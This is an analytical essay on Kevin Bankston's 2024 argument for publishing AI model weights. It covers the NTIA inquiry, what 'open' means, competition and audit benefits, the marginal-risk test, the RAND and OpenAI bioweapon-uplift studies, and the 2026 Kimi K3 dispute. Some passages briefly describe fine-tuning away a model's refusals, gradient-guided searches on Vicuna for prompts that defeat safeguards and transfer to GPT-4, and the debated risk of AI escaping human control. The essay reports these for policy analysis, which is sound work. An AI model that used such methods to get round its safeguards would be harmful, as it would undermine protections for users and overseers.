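# Kevin Bankston's case for open AI models

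## Who Kevin Bankston is and what was being decided in 2024

Kevin Bankston is an American civil liberties lawyer and a senior adviser at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington. In 2024 he argued that developers of artificial intelligence should remain free to publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers a model needs to run. He said that publishing weights brings large benefits, many of them already visible, and that the evidence of added danger was too weak to justify broad restrictions. He limited this claim to the models of 2024 and those about to appear, leaving open the possibility of restrictions later.

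Bankston made his case during a government inquiry into AI models whose weights anyone can download. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that advises the president on technology policy, whether the United States should do anything about these models.

Bankston worked on free speech law and surveillance lawsuits before he took up the question of open AI models. He started in 2001 at the American Civil Liberties Union, litigating internet speech cases. He then spent nearly ten years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, where he was a lead counsel in suits against the National Security Agency and AT&T over warrantless wiretapping, according to Bryant, in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*. In 2012 he went to CDT to direct its Free Expression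 Project, and he later ran the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank. In much of this work, he opposed concentrated control, by the state or by companies, over what people can say and read.

From 2019, Bankston spent four years as the first AI policy director at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models. The law professor Kevin Werbach interviewed him in October 2024 on his podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, and said Meta was by then the only leading AI company still releasing the weights of its most powerful models. Bankston's position therefore suited his former employer's business. He told Werbach that he was on parental leave for much of the decision-making about Llama. He was also frank about Meta's motives, saying that the company sells no cloud access to models, so giving away weights costs it little and slows down rivals that do sell access. He told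 Bryant that he does not always agree with Meta's choices. His connection to Meta is a good reason to check his factual claims against other people's evidence, but it doesn't fully explain his view, since he distrusted gatekeepers long before he took the job.

He returned to CDT in 2023 and founded its AI Governance Lab with Miranda Bogen, a colleague from Meta who directs the lab. He still appears to be CDT's senior adviser on AI governance. Georgetown Law's biography of him, undated but still online in May 2026, lists him in that post and as an adjunct professor who teaches a course on generative AI, free speech and copyright.

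### Weights, and what "open" means

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. To train the model, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text, the program predicts each next word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment.

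Bankston described the weights to Werbach as a map of meaning on which "dog" lies close to "puppy". This fairly describes the weights that give each fragment of text its coordinates, but most of the weights are used later to combine them. The important fact for policy is that whoever has the file of weights can run the model, and everyone else needs somebody's permission.

A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed host controls. Bankston's example was OpenAI, whose customers in 2024 either paid $20 a month to use ChatGPT on its website or paid to connect their own software to the model. Neither group had access to the weights. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Bankston wrote with 24 others, calls such a model "open" even if the developer releases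 nothing else and attaches conditions to its use.

Publishing a model's weights is much less than making it open source. Open source software comes as code that a programmer can read, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for any purpose. No human can read weights in any useful sense, and many open-weight models have licences that restrict what people can do with them. CDT (2024), in its comments to NTIA, described an emerging practice of publishing models under "Responsible AI Licenses", which forbid certain uses for safety reasons.

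Bankston discussed the more commercial restrictions in Llama's licence with Werbach. Any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, a clause he thought was aimed at Google and Microsoft. The original terms also barred developers from using Llama's outputs to build other models. Meta later allowed this but required developers to label the resulting models as built with Llama. Bankston thought Meta should remove the 700-million-user clause or stop calling Llama open source.

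The fullest treatment of these distinctions came from a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 scholars and practitioners, held by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Bankston co-authored the resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and then subdivides each. The data include the text used for the main training, the smaller sets used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose), the human preferences used to shape its answers, and the tests used to grade it. A developer can release or withhold each piece separately, and each has its own documentation, safeguards and licence.

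Two models that both count as open can therefore differ greatly. Meta released Llama's weights under a restrictive licence. EleutherAI, a research group, released a family of 16 models called Pythia, with 154 snapshots of each model from during training and tools to reconstruct the exact order of the training data. Researchers can use Pythia to study how a model comes to memorise a passage, or where a bias entered, in ways that Llama's weights do not permit.

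Basdevant and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system built around it. Someone who builds a chatbot on open weights can add a filter that screens its answers, so the product's safety depends on more than the weights. They compare earlier methods of grading openness, some of which rank models along a gradient, while others give a score or a yes or no. They deliberately don't set a list of requirements. The terminology is still unsettled, and in *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose replacing "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI", again because openness comes in degrees.

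Although openness is a gradient, the policy fight was about one point on it, the release of model weights. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained why at a December 2023 panel, whose captions CDT published as *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2023). She said that many of the feared harms become possible as soon as the weights are out, while the full benefits of open source often also require the training data, code and documentation. This is awkward for Bankston's side, because a developer who publishes only the weights may create most of the risk while providing only part of the benefit.

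### Five properties that cut both ways

Kapoor and colleagues accept that dividing models into open and closed is crude. They use the division because a developer gives up exclusive control when it publishes a model's weights, and they list five resulting differences between open-weight and closed models.

1. More people can get it. Small firms, students and journalists obtain a model they could never have afforded to train. Limits on who may download it are hard to enforce, as Meta found in March 2023 when the first LLaMA escaped the researchers it was meant for. Skill and the price of hardware still keep some people out.
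2. Users can change it much more freely. They can fine-tune it, store its weights less precisely so that it fits a smaller machine, or cut parts away. Fine-tuning can improve a model's command of a neglected language, and it can also remove the model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, and customers can undo safeguards there as well, but the developer decides what methods to allow.
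3. It runs on the user's own hardware. A hospital or bank can put confidential records through it without sending them to another company.
4. The developer cannot take it back. A website can stop offering the file, but existing copies survive and people can pass them on. For a scientist that permanence is valuable, because closed developers regularly retire models and leave earlier experiments impossible to repeat.
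5. The developer does not see what people do with it. On a private computer nobody else does either, which protects an honest user's privacy and a criminal's equally well. Companies that host models for others know which ones they are running, so some monitoring is possible there. Developers of open-weight models also lose the record of users' conversations that closed developers learn from.

Each of the five has benefits and drawbacks, though the first three look like advantages and the last two like defects. So when a model is released, a government cannot allow hospitals to fine-tune it while preventing swindlers from doing the same. It can either restrict the whole release or go after particular uses later. Bankston prefers the latter. His test for whether restricting a release might be justified is marginal risk, meaning how much danger the weights add beyond what closed models and tools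 such as web search already pose.

### The question put to NTIA

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, 270 days to consult the public, report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and recommend policy. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. Under the order, a foundation model was dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

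At CDT's December panel, Bankston questioned using model size as the threshold. He argued that several of the most feared harms, including help with biological weapons, did not require the largest models. Seger agreed about biology but defended a threshold based on computing power as a clear starting point for the more speculative dangers of very capable systems.

By Bankston's account, which he offered "as best we can tell", the White House asked because some officials at the National Security Council and at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, were worried about weapons and hacking and were considering restrictions on publication. Others persuaded the administration to study the matter first. CDT's comments lend this account some support, quoting Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of that bureau, as saying in December 2023 that his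 department was having discussions about large language models and that a team was working on the answer. Restrictions were therefore possible, although none had been proposed.

The formal request for comment, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, followed on 20 February 2024, with a deadline 30 days after publication. The agency acknowledged that neither "open" nor "widely available" had a settled meaning, and the first of its nine questions asked how to define them. It listed benefits, including competition, research and outside oversight, and harms, including fake intimate images and mass disinformation. It also asked how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and whether the order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a useful long-term measure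 of risk.

NTIA also asked how the risks of published weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. This question suited Bankston, whose own test is nearly the same. The agency's eventual advice to keep monitoring and hold off on restrictions also suited him.

### Whose words these are

The interview with Werbach is the best evidence of Bankston's own views. It was friendly, and Werbach disclosed that he had signed an open letter CDT wrote on the subject, but he pressed Bankston on how easily a hostile user can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The transcript garbles names and some phrases, so its exact wording deserves little weight. Bankston asked listeners to attribute his remarks on free speech law to "Kevin the scholar" and not to CDT.

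The most detailed statement of the case is the 40-page filing that CDT sent to NTIA on 27 March 2024. It is written in CDT's name and lists Bankston only at the end, as the contact. But Werbach credits it to Bankston in the podcast episode's notes, *Kevin Bankston the Value of Open AI Models*, and Bankston boasted in the interview that NTIA had cited it more than any other comment. He probably wrote much of it, and he plainly stands behind it. Still, it states CDT's position and is slightly more cautious than he is in conversation. CDT called the benefits "likely substantial", while Bankston tends to describe benefits that are already happening.

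The co-authored papers are weaker evidence. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford led *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and its authors state that their views are not necessarily their employers'. Bankston did adopt its main conclusion when he summarized the paper together with CDT's comments for Werbach. The paper from the Columbia meeting has 16 authors and is descriptive, so it shows how he thinks about the term "open" but little about which laws he would accept. Each paper also has a co-author from Meta.

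The captioner of the December 2023 panel seems to have swapped two speakers early on. A long defence of open source appears under the name of Peter Cihon, of the software platform GitHub, but it is almost certainly Bankston's. The speaker goes on to describe what worries "us" at CDT, and Seger addresses him as Kevin in reply.

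## The benefits: competition, research and outside scrutiny

Bankston begins his case for the benefits with the roughly thirty-year record of open source software. CDT asked NTIA to imagine someone reading a blog post on a phone and sending a friend the link. The website probably runs on Linux and Apache, both open source, and there is a good chance it uses WordPress, as 43% of websites do. Android runs 63% of the world's phones, and WhatsApp encrypts messages with an open source protocol from Signal.

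Researchers at Harvard Business School estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Businesses in a separate survey guessed four times as much. CDT also credited open source with limiting the power of dominant firms. Firefox kept Microsoft's Internet Explorer from taking almost the whole browser market, and Android let phone makers such as Samsung and Motorola compete with Apple without writing their own operating systems.

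CDT admitted that the comparison has limits. Google used Android and its Chrome browser to increase its own power, and its rivals Apple and Microsoft are still among the most valuable firms in the world. The security argument also applies less well to models. Programmers find flaws in open source code by reading it, but nobody can read weights. The usual worry about a model is harmful behaviour, not a coding mistake, and a developer who corrects the behaviour cannot make everyone install the fix. Users of ordinary software normally want the repaired version, but a criminal may prefer the original model. The history of software is therefore good evidence that free components cut costs and help challengers, but much weaker evidence that openness makes models safe.

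Bankston sees three kinds of benefit in open-weight models: they spread power, speed up research and let outsiders check what a model does.

### Power in the market and in the culture

A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on the model's owner, who can raise the price, retire a version or change the terms of use. Businesses that CDT interviewed complained that such changes made it hard to keep their products stable and to write contracts with clients. Fine-tuning increases this dependence, because a customer who pays to fine-tune a closed model usually can't move the fine-tuned model to another provider. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the new weights and can move them between hosts or run them in-house.

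The same freedom helps people whom large developers neglect. The big models of 2024 worked best in English, and their owners had little commercial reason to perfect them in smaller languages. Researchers used Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages that also took account of local norms and law. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a committed advocate of openness, gives a more recent example in its survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

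Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop or phone, so individuals as well as hospitals and banks can keep their prompts private. Local models also work offline. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. But the models people can run privately are less capable than the best ones. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one score. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind the leader, but few individuals own a server.

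Bankston's argument about culture is closest to his earlier work. If most people get their information and writing help from a few closed models, the owners of those models decide what knowledge and expression the technology allows. CDT thought this should worry the left and the right equally, and compared open-weight models to decentralised social networks, where different communities set different rules. It also worried that if every employer screens applicants with the same model, anyone the model wrongly rejects will be rejected by every employer.

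This argument is plausible, but in 2024 it was mostly a prediction. Publishing weights makes variety possible but doesn't ensure it, because many users will accept the behaviour the original developer built in. The argument is strongest for the minority of users with both a reason to change a model and the skill to do it.

### Cheap variants and repeatable science

Most of the cost of a language model is its initial training. Someone who starts from published weights skips that stage and pays only for fine-tuning. CDT listed three chatbots that researchers made from Llama in 2023: Alpaca (under $600), Vicuna (about $300) and Koala (about $100). In early tests, all three performed nearly as well as the version of ChatGPT then available.

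Those prices exclude what Meta spent on Llama. Vicuna also owed part of its skill to a closed model, since it was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the tests were preliminary. Still, a university group could now make a useful variant of a large model for less than the price of a laptop, provided somebody else had paid for the original and given it away.

Closed models have benefited from openness too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Bankston traced the whole AI boom to that decision in his interview on The Road to Accountable AI. This is a better argument for publishing research than for publishing weights, because Google could have described the transformer fully in a paper without releasing any trained models.

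The argument from scientific practice applies more directly to weights, since scientists can repeat an experiment only while they still have the model. CDT cited a review of more than 400 papers on using AI to read medical images of COVID-19 patients, in which almost all the best papers relied on open models. That may only mean that careful researchers prefer open tools, but it at least suggests that good medical research would suffer if researchers could no longer get open models.

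### What an outside auditor can see

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs. Auditors find only the problems they think to look for, and their results are hard to reproduce because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

A white-box auditor has the model's weights and can calculate how much each part of an input affects the output. If a model recommends refusing a loan, for example, the auditor can work out which words in the application pushed it towards refusal. The same calculation can guide a search for inputs that trigger harmful answers, which is far quicker than guessing. Researchers used this method on Vicuna to look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, then tried those prompts on GPT-4. So open-weight models can reveal faults in closed ones, although attackers can use the same method.

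Outside researchers need permission to test a model as much as they need the technique. In March 2024, more than 300 researchers signed an open letter complaining that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing. A company can't cut off a researcher who has downloaded the model's weights. Civil rights groups also had an interest in outside testing. The National Fair Housing Alliance was among the 23 organisations that signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter to the commerce secretary that named Bankston as a contact. The signatories argued that open models make it easier for regulators and journalists to check whether AI systems obey laws against discrimination.

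CDT's main example was *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The study adapted an experiment in which listeners rate speakers after hearing recordings in two dialects. The researchers took texts such as tweets in African American English and matched many of them with versions in standard American English that meant the same thing. They put each text into a prompt about what its author was like, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "brilliant". The prompts never mentioned race. The adjectives came from studies of Americans' racial stereotypes dating back to 1933, so the researchers could compare the models with people of different periods.

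When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4 linked them most strongly to the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who merely wrote in African American English, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the 12 models in the study, the hidden associations most resembled the human stereotypes of 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials.

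Companies train models on human feedback to make their answers more acceptable. This training improved the models' answers to questions about race but left the hidden associations in place. An auditor who only asked direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

Hofmann and colleagues could not run every test on GPT-4. One analysis needed the probability of every adjective on the list, but OpenAI's service provided probabilities only for the five word fragments most likely to come next. They also left GPT-4 out of the analyses that used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text, because the service gave them no way to calculate it.

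The study shows that outsiders need better access, but it supports publishing weights less strongly than CDT implied. The researchers found the alarming results about GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary closed service. They lacked a fuller list of probabilities, which OpenAI could have supplied without releasing the model. A company could go further and let approved auditors inspect its weights in private. CDT answers that a company able to choose its auditors can also turn away the awkward ones. That is a fair objection to voluntary schemes, but it would be much weaker if auditors had a legal right to inspect the weights.

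Outside scrutiny also depends on access to training data. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse images in LAION, a dataset used for both open and closed models. He could search the dataset because its makers had published it. Publishing the weights of a model trained on LAION would not have led him to the images.

### Who still owns the computers

In their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker doubted that openness shifts much power away from the largest firms. Even when a model's weights are published, those firms still control the computing power and data needed to train it, and the products and cloud services through which most people use it. A start-up that builds on Llama may still have to rent chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it depends on Meta for any new version.

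Bankston said on The Road to Accountable AI that Meta also gets free help, because it can watch how outsiders customise its models and build the best ideas into its own products.

An essay on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, draws on the paper. Its author accepts many of the benefits Bankston lists but considers openness insufficient, because computing power and data remain too scarce and expensive for most would-be competitors. The author also warns that companies can use the label "open" as publicity while they consolidate their position, and proposes publicly funded computing, open datasets and stronger antitrust enforcement as remedies.

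CDT cited *Open (For Business)* in a footnote but never answered it. It used the paper to support the claim that the market for closed models tends towards concentration because computing is so expensive. But anyone who trains an open-weight model faces that expense too. CDT came closest to replying when it said that open source is "not a silver bullet" for competition. It argued that Google did gain power from Android, but that Apple and Microsoft would be even harder to challenge if Google had never tried.

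The Android example is a good reply to anyone who thinks openness achieves nothing, since customers benefit when one giant undercuts another. But it doesn't answer the critics' main point, because every firm in the example is a giant and Android did not change that. The critics, however, give no reason to restrict weights. They want public computing and antitrust enforcement in addition to openness, and Bankston could accept both without weakening his case.

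### What had happened by 2026

Competition developed much as Bankston predicted. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open-weight models held the next four. In figures collected by Mozilla, the gap between them varied greatly with the task.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall score on the Artificial Analysis index | Best open-weight model 3 points behind the closed leader |
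| Price of that open-weight model | 60% of the closed leader's |
| Average time lag, as estimated by Epoch AI | About 4 months |
| Professional work graded by experts | Closed model ahead by 92 Elo points |
| Finding several facts in a very long text | Closed model 89%, open-weight model 41% |

Anthropic's closed model, Fable 5, leads K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Vendors ran most of the task-by-task tests on their own models, and the gap widens again whenever a closed developer releases something new. Even so, an open model that lags by months gives most buyers a real alternative. The lowest price for a model of GPT-4's standard also fell by a factor of about 60 in under four years. Openness doesn't explain all of that drop, because hardware improved and closed developers also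 competed on price.

Eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Bankston's 2024 examples had suggested different suppliers. This is a mixed result for the argument about culture. There are more publishers than before, and users can retrain what they download. But Bankston pointed out on The Road to Accountable AI that Chinese rules require models to follow the party line. Many of the most popular open weights therefore come from companies under state censorship.

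The scrutiny argument has fared worst. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data in the detail required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Outsiders can test these models thoroughly, but they can't search the training data as Thiel searched LAION. A public consortium in Switzerland showed that fuller disclosure is possible by releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code.

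Mozilla's survey of developers also gives the critics some support. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but their projects with open models reached customers less often, by 12 percentage points. The obstacle they named most often was the cost of computing and infrastructure, at 27%. Mozilla, however, blames the gap on poor tools, because larger companies have more money to spend but did no better with open models than small companies did.

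All these benefits depend on companies continuing to publish their models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied why companies do this, using data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six marks, for its weights, licence, data, design, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They then built an economic model in which companies choose how open to be and outside developers choose what to build on.

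They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, companies accept the loss because outside developers produce ideas and data that improve the next model. An extra hundred developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scored 0.17. This is the free help that Bankston described at Meta. It also fits Widder, West and Whittaker's argument, since the gains go to the company that already owns the computers.

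The exact split between short-run and long-run motives is not very reliable. To estimate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu first assumed that each new adopter was worth 2.5 units to the company. In the next step they put the same value at 0.03, and the calculation became unstable when they tried to reconcile the two. They also left out competition from closed models.

Jamison and Yu's finding about adoption does not rest on that assumption. They estimate that the effect of extra openness on a model's popularity with developers is 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's quality. The effect is positive for a typical model, falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the sample, which scored up to 0.575. They suspect this is because few developers can run the largest models themselves, so they gain less from having the weights. Companies also have more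 to lose by giving away a model they could sell, and openness in the sample declined as models approached the frontier. Leaving developers free to publish, as Bankston asked, therefore doesn't guarantee that they will publish their best models.

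## Does publishing weights add danger? The marginal-risk test

Even large benefits might not justify publishing weights that make serious attacks easier. Bankston's test is marginal risk, the danger that publishing the weights adds beyond what is already available. If a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, restricting the model would achieve little. Bankston told Werbach on The Road to Accountable AI that without a meaningful marginal risk, governments have no reason to single out open models.

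Kapoor and colleagues, Bankston among them, adapted the method from computer security and divided it into six steps.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse and says who would attempt it and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
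4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If the comparison is with a closed model, the analyst has to check how well that model's safeguards really work.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and got opposite results. The first was automated searching for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had long used tools for this, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk low.

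The second was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use that version without any skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, and people had already used them to harm others. Here the researchers found a considerable marginal risk and no good defence.

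So the test can count against openness. A month later, CDT was vaguer. It told NTIA that the marginal risk was unclear for "a number of" content harms, and pointed out that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed Microsoft tool.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One was a 2023 paper by Seger and her co-authors, whose discussion of cyberattacks gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. If nobody has measured a risk properly, the policy depends on who has the burden of proof, and CDT put it on those who wanted restrictions.

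### Two experiments on biological weapons

CDT relied mainly on two studies from January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the think tank RAND had 12 teams of three researchers role-play planning a biological attack. There were four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

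Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan that scored very low on either did badly overall.

Plans made with the internet alone averaged 3.52 and plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and none was good enough to carry out. The difference of −0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

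This is weak evidence that chatbots gave no help. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the chatbots' effect, so the results are compatible with chatbots improving plans by over a fifth or making them much worse. Differences between teams mattered more than chatbots did. Three extra teams outside the main comparison all had chatbots. Two of them knew little biology and came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The other, which was skilled at getting round safeguards, came first, mainly by reading published research, although it had fewer judges and skipped the final round of scoring.

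Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their researchers may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, and that the study's design may have kept any team from producing a workable plan. Either problem could hide a real danger. The result is also hard to apply to open weights. One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The experiment therefore partly measured how well refusals worked, but someone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away.

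The other study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). According to an online post that quotes it, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, the participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then set them tasks from different stages of creating a biological threat. It found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

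An even split would have put about 25 people in each group being compared. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a modest but real benefit could easily have looked like chance.

CDT told NTIA that the participants in OpenAI's study worked in teams, but Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they worked individually. Walsh also thought RAND overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, since its experiment covered only planning.

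Bankston told Werbach that the small differences were unsurprising, since models are trained on material from the internet. The two studies are reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't transform the planning of biological attacks. They could not rule out a smaller effect, and neither tested what a determined group could do with weights it could retrain.

### Materials, skill and choke points

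CDT's second argument doesn't depend on these experiments. Even if a model supplied useful knowledge, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. CDT cited Michael Montague, an analyst at the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI catastrophe. He concluded that malicious people with few resources could not produce a biological threat agent. There is some historical support for this. Mouton and colleagues reported that terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

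If physical obstacles matter most, governments should concentrate on the points where an attacker has to obtain something physical. The main example is DNA synthesis. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a law could require suppliers to screen orders and customers. Screening works equally well whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or a library. Experts at a 2023 meeting hosted by the Rockefeller Foundation made six proposals on AI and biosecurity, and only one was about limiting what chatbots reveal.

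Screening DNA orders is a good idea whether or not a government restricts weights, but a government can do both. Lack of knowledge has also stopped attackers before. Mouton and colleagues themselves wrote that the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attempts with botulinum toxin failed because the cult poorly understood the bacterium.

Later evidence supports CDT's claim about skill more than its claim about information. Models now outscore most experts on written tests of virology, genetics and cloning, and novices who use them can too. Novices gain much less from models in the laboratory, partly because they can't handle the equipment or tell when the model is wrong. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology. The model answered long written questions very well but fell far short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

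### Hacking, loss of control and China

On hacking, CDT argued that defenders get the same tools as attackers and can use them to find and repair flaws first. It cited a study in which Microsoft and OpenAI found that attackers were using AI as one more productivity tool, with no especially novel methods. CDT admitted that models differ from ordinary software and that defenders might not come out ahead. Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind their own low estimate more precisely. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not drastically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

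CDT was more sceptical of the fear that AI could escape human control. It said nobody should dismiss the risk out of hand, since even a small chance of such a disaster matters. But it called the risk speculative, because the main arguments predated language models and had changed little since, and because it was unclear how a model would gain control of the physical resources it needed. An argument's age has little bearing on whether it is right. Kapoor and colleagues left this danger out of their analysis and said their framework could not handle risks that nobody yet understands, so a finding of low marginal risk does not cover it.

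By October 2024, Bankston thought China had become the most important consideration for American policymakers. He argued that China could get comparable models from France, the United Arab Emirates or its own laboratories, so American restrictions would mostly slow American companies. The restrictions would also leave customers in Africa, South America and the Middle East to Chinese suppliers.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gave NTIA the opposite view. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, pointed out that the United States was limiting China's access to advanced chips to keep it from training powerful models. A Chinese company can get around those limits by downloading a finished American model. Withers also thought open weights most helped countries with weaker models, and America was then ahead.

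This was a serious objection while the best open weights were American. By 2026 most of the popular ones were Chinese, so an American ban on publishing would have kept little from China. Bankston was right that foreign weights would be available, but too optimistic about the competition, because he expected censorship to make Chinese models much less useful abroad.

### Weights that nobody can recall

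CDT cited research that found the safeguards of both open and closed models to be fragile. But a company that runs a closed model can respond when its safeguards fail. Microsoft changed its filters after the Taylor Swift images, and the voice company ElevenLabs blocked the user who had faked President Biden's voice for automated phone calls. CDT conceded that the publisher of an open-weight model can't do any of this because it doesn't control the copies. CDT also noted, correctly, that companies enforce their rules imperfectly, but their enforcement still stops some people.

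Withers added that a model's danger can grow after its release. Someone may discover a technique that brings out abilities the developer never noticed. A state may also fine-tune the model on its private collections of hacking methods. A risk assessment at publication can miss both, and the weights will already be public by the time anyone notices.

Another weakness of the marginal-risk test is that small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new open-weight model made some attack 10% easier than the last one did, every release would look minor, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as easy (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it compared the model with existing open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and often found one that already scored about as well. That comparison was useful, but the next developer can make the same one with gpt-oss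 as the new baseline. Analysts can avoid this problem by also measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023.

Critics also worry that clear evidence may arrive only after a disaster. A government can't retrieve weights after they are published. It can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, though it can't recover the lost research and competition. This difference is a good reason to demand less evidence before acting on the worst dangers, but a government should still demand some, because a rule against any release that might conceivably prove harmful would forbid every release.

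### The dispute over Kimi K3

These arguments returned in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* that the growing use of Chinese open-weight models abroad was already worrying Washington.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post about the model that he was surprised China allowed its release, although he "might be fine" with weights that posed "this level of marginal risk". Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, quotes him as calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". Ball also argued that they discourage investment in AI and would eventually turn AI into a state-provided public service, which he called "full AI communism".

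Ball predicted that the Trump administration would scare American companies away from Chinese weights by creating legal uncertainty. The venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Ball then said that this was a prediction, not a recommendation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026). He said he supported open weights until AI became too dangerous for them, and that it would be a sad day when that happened.

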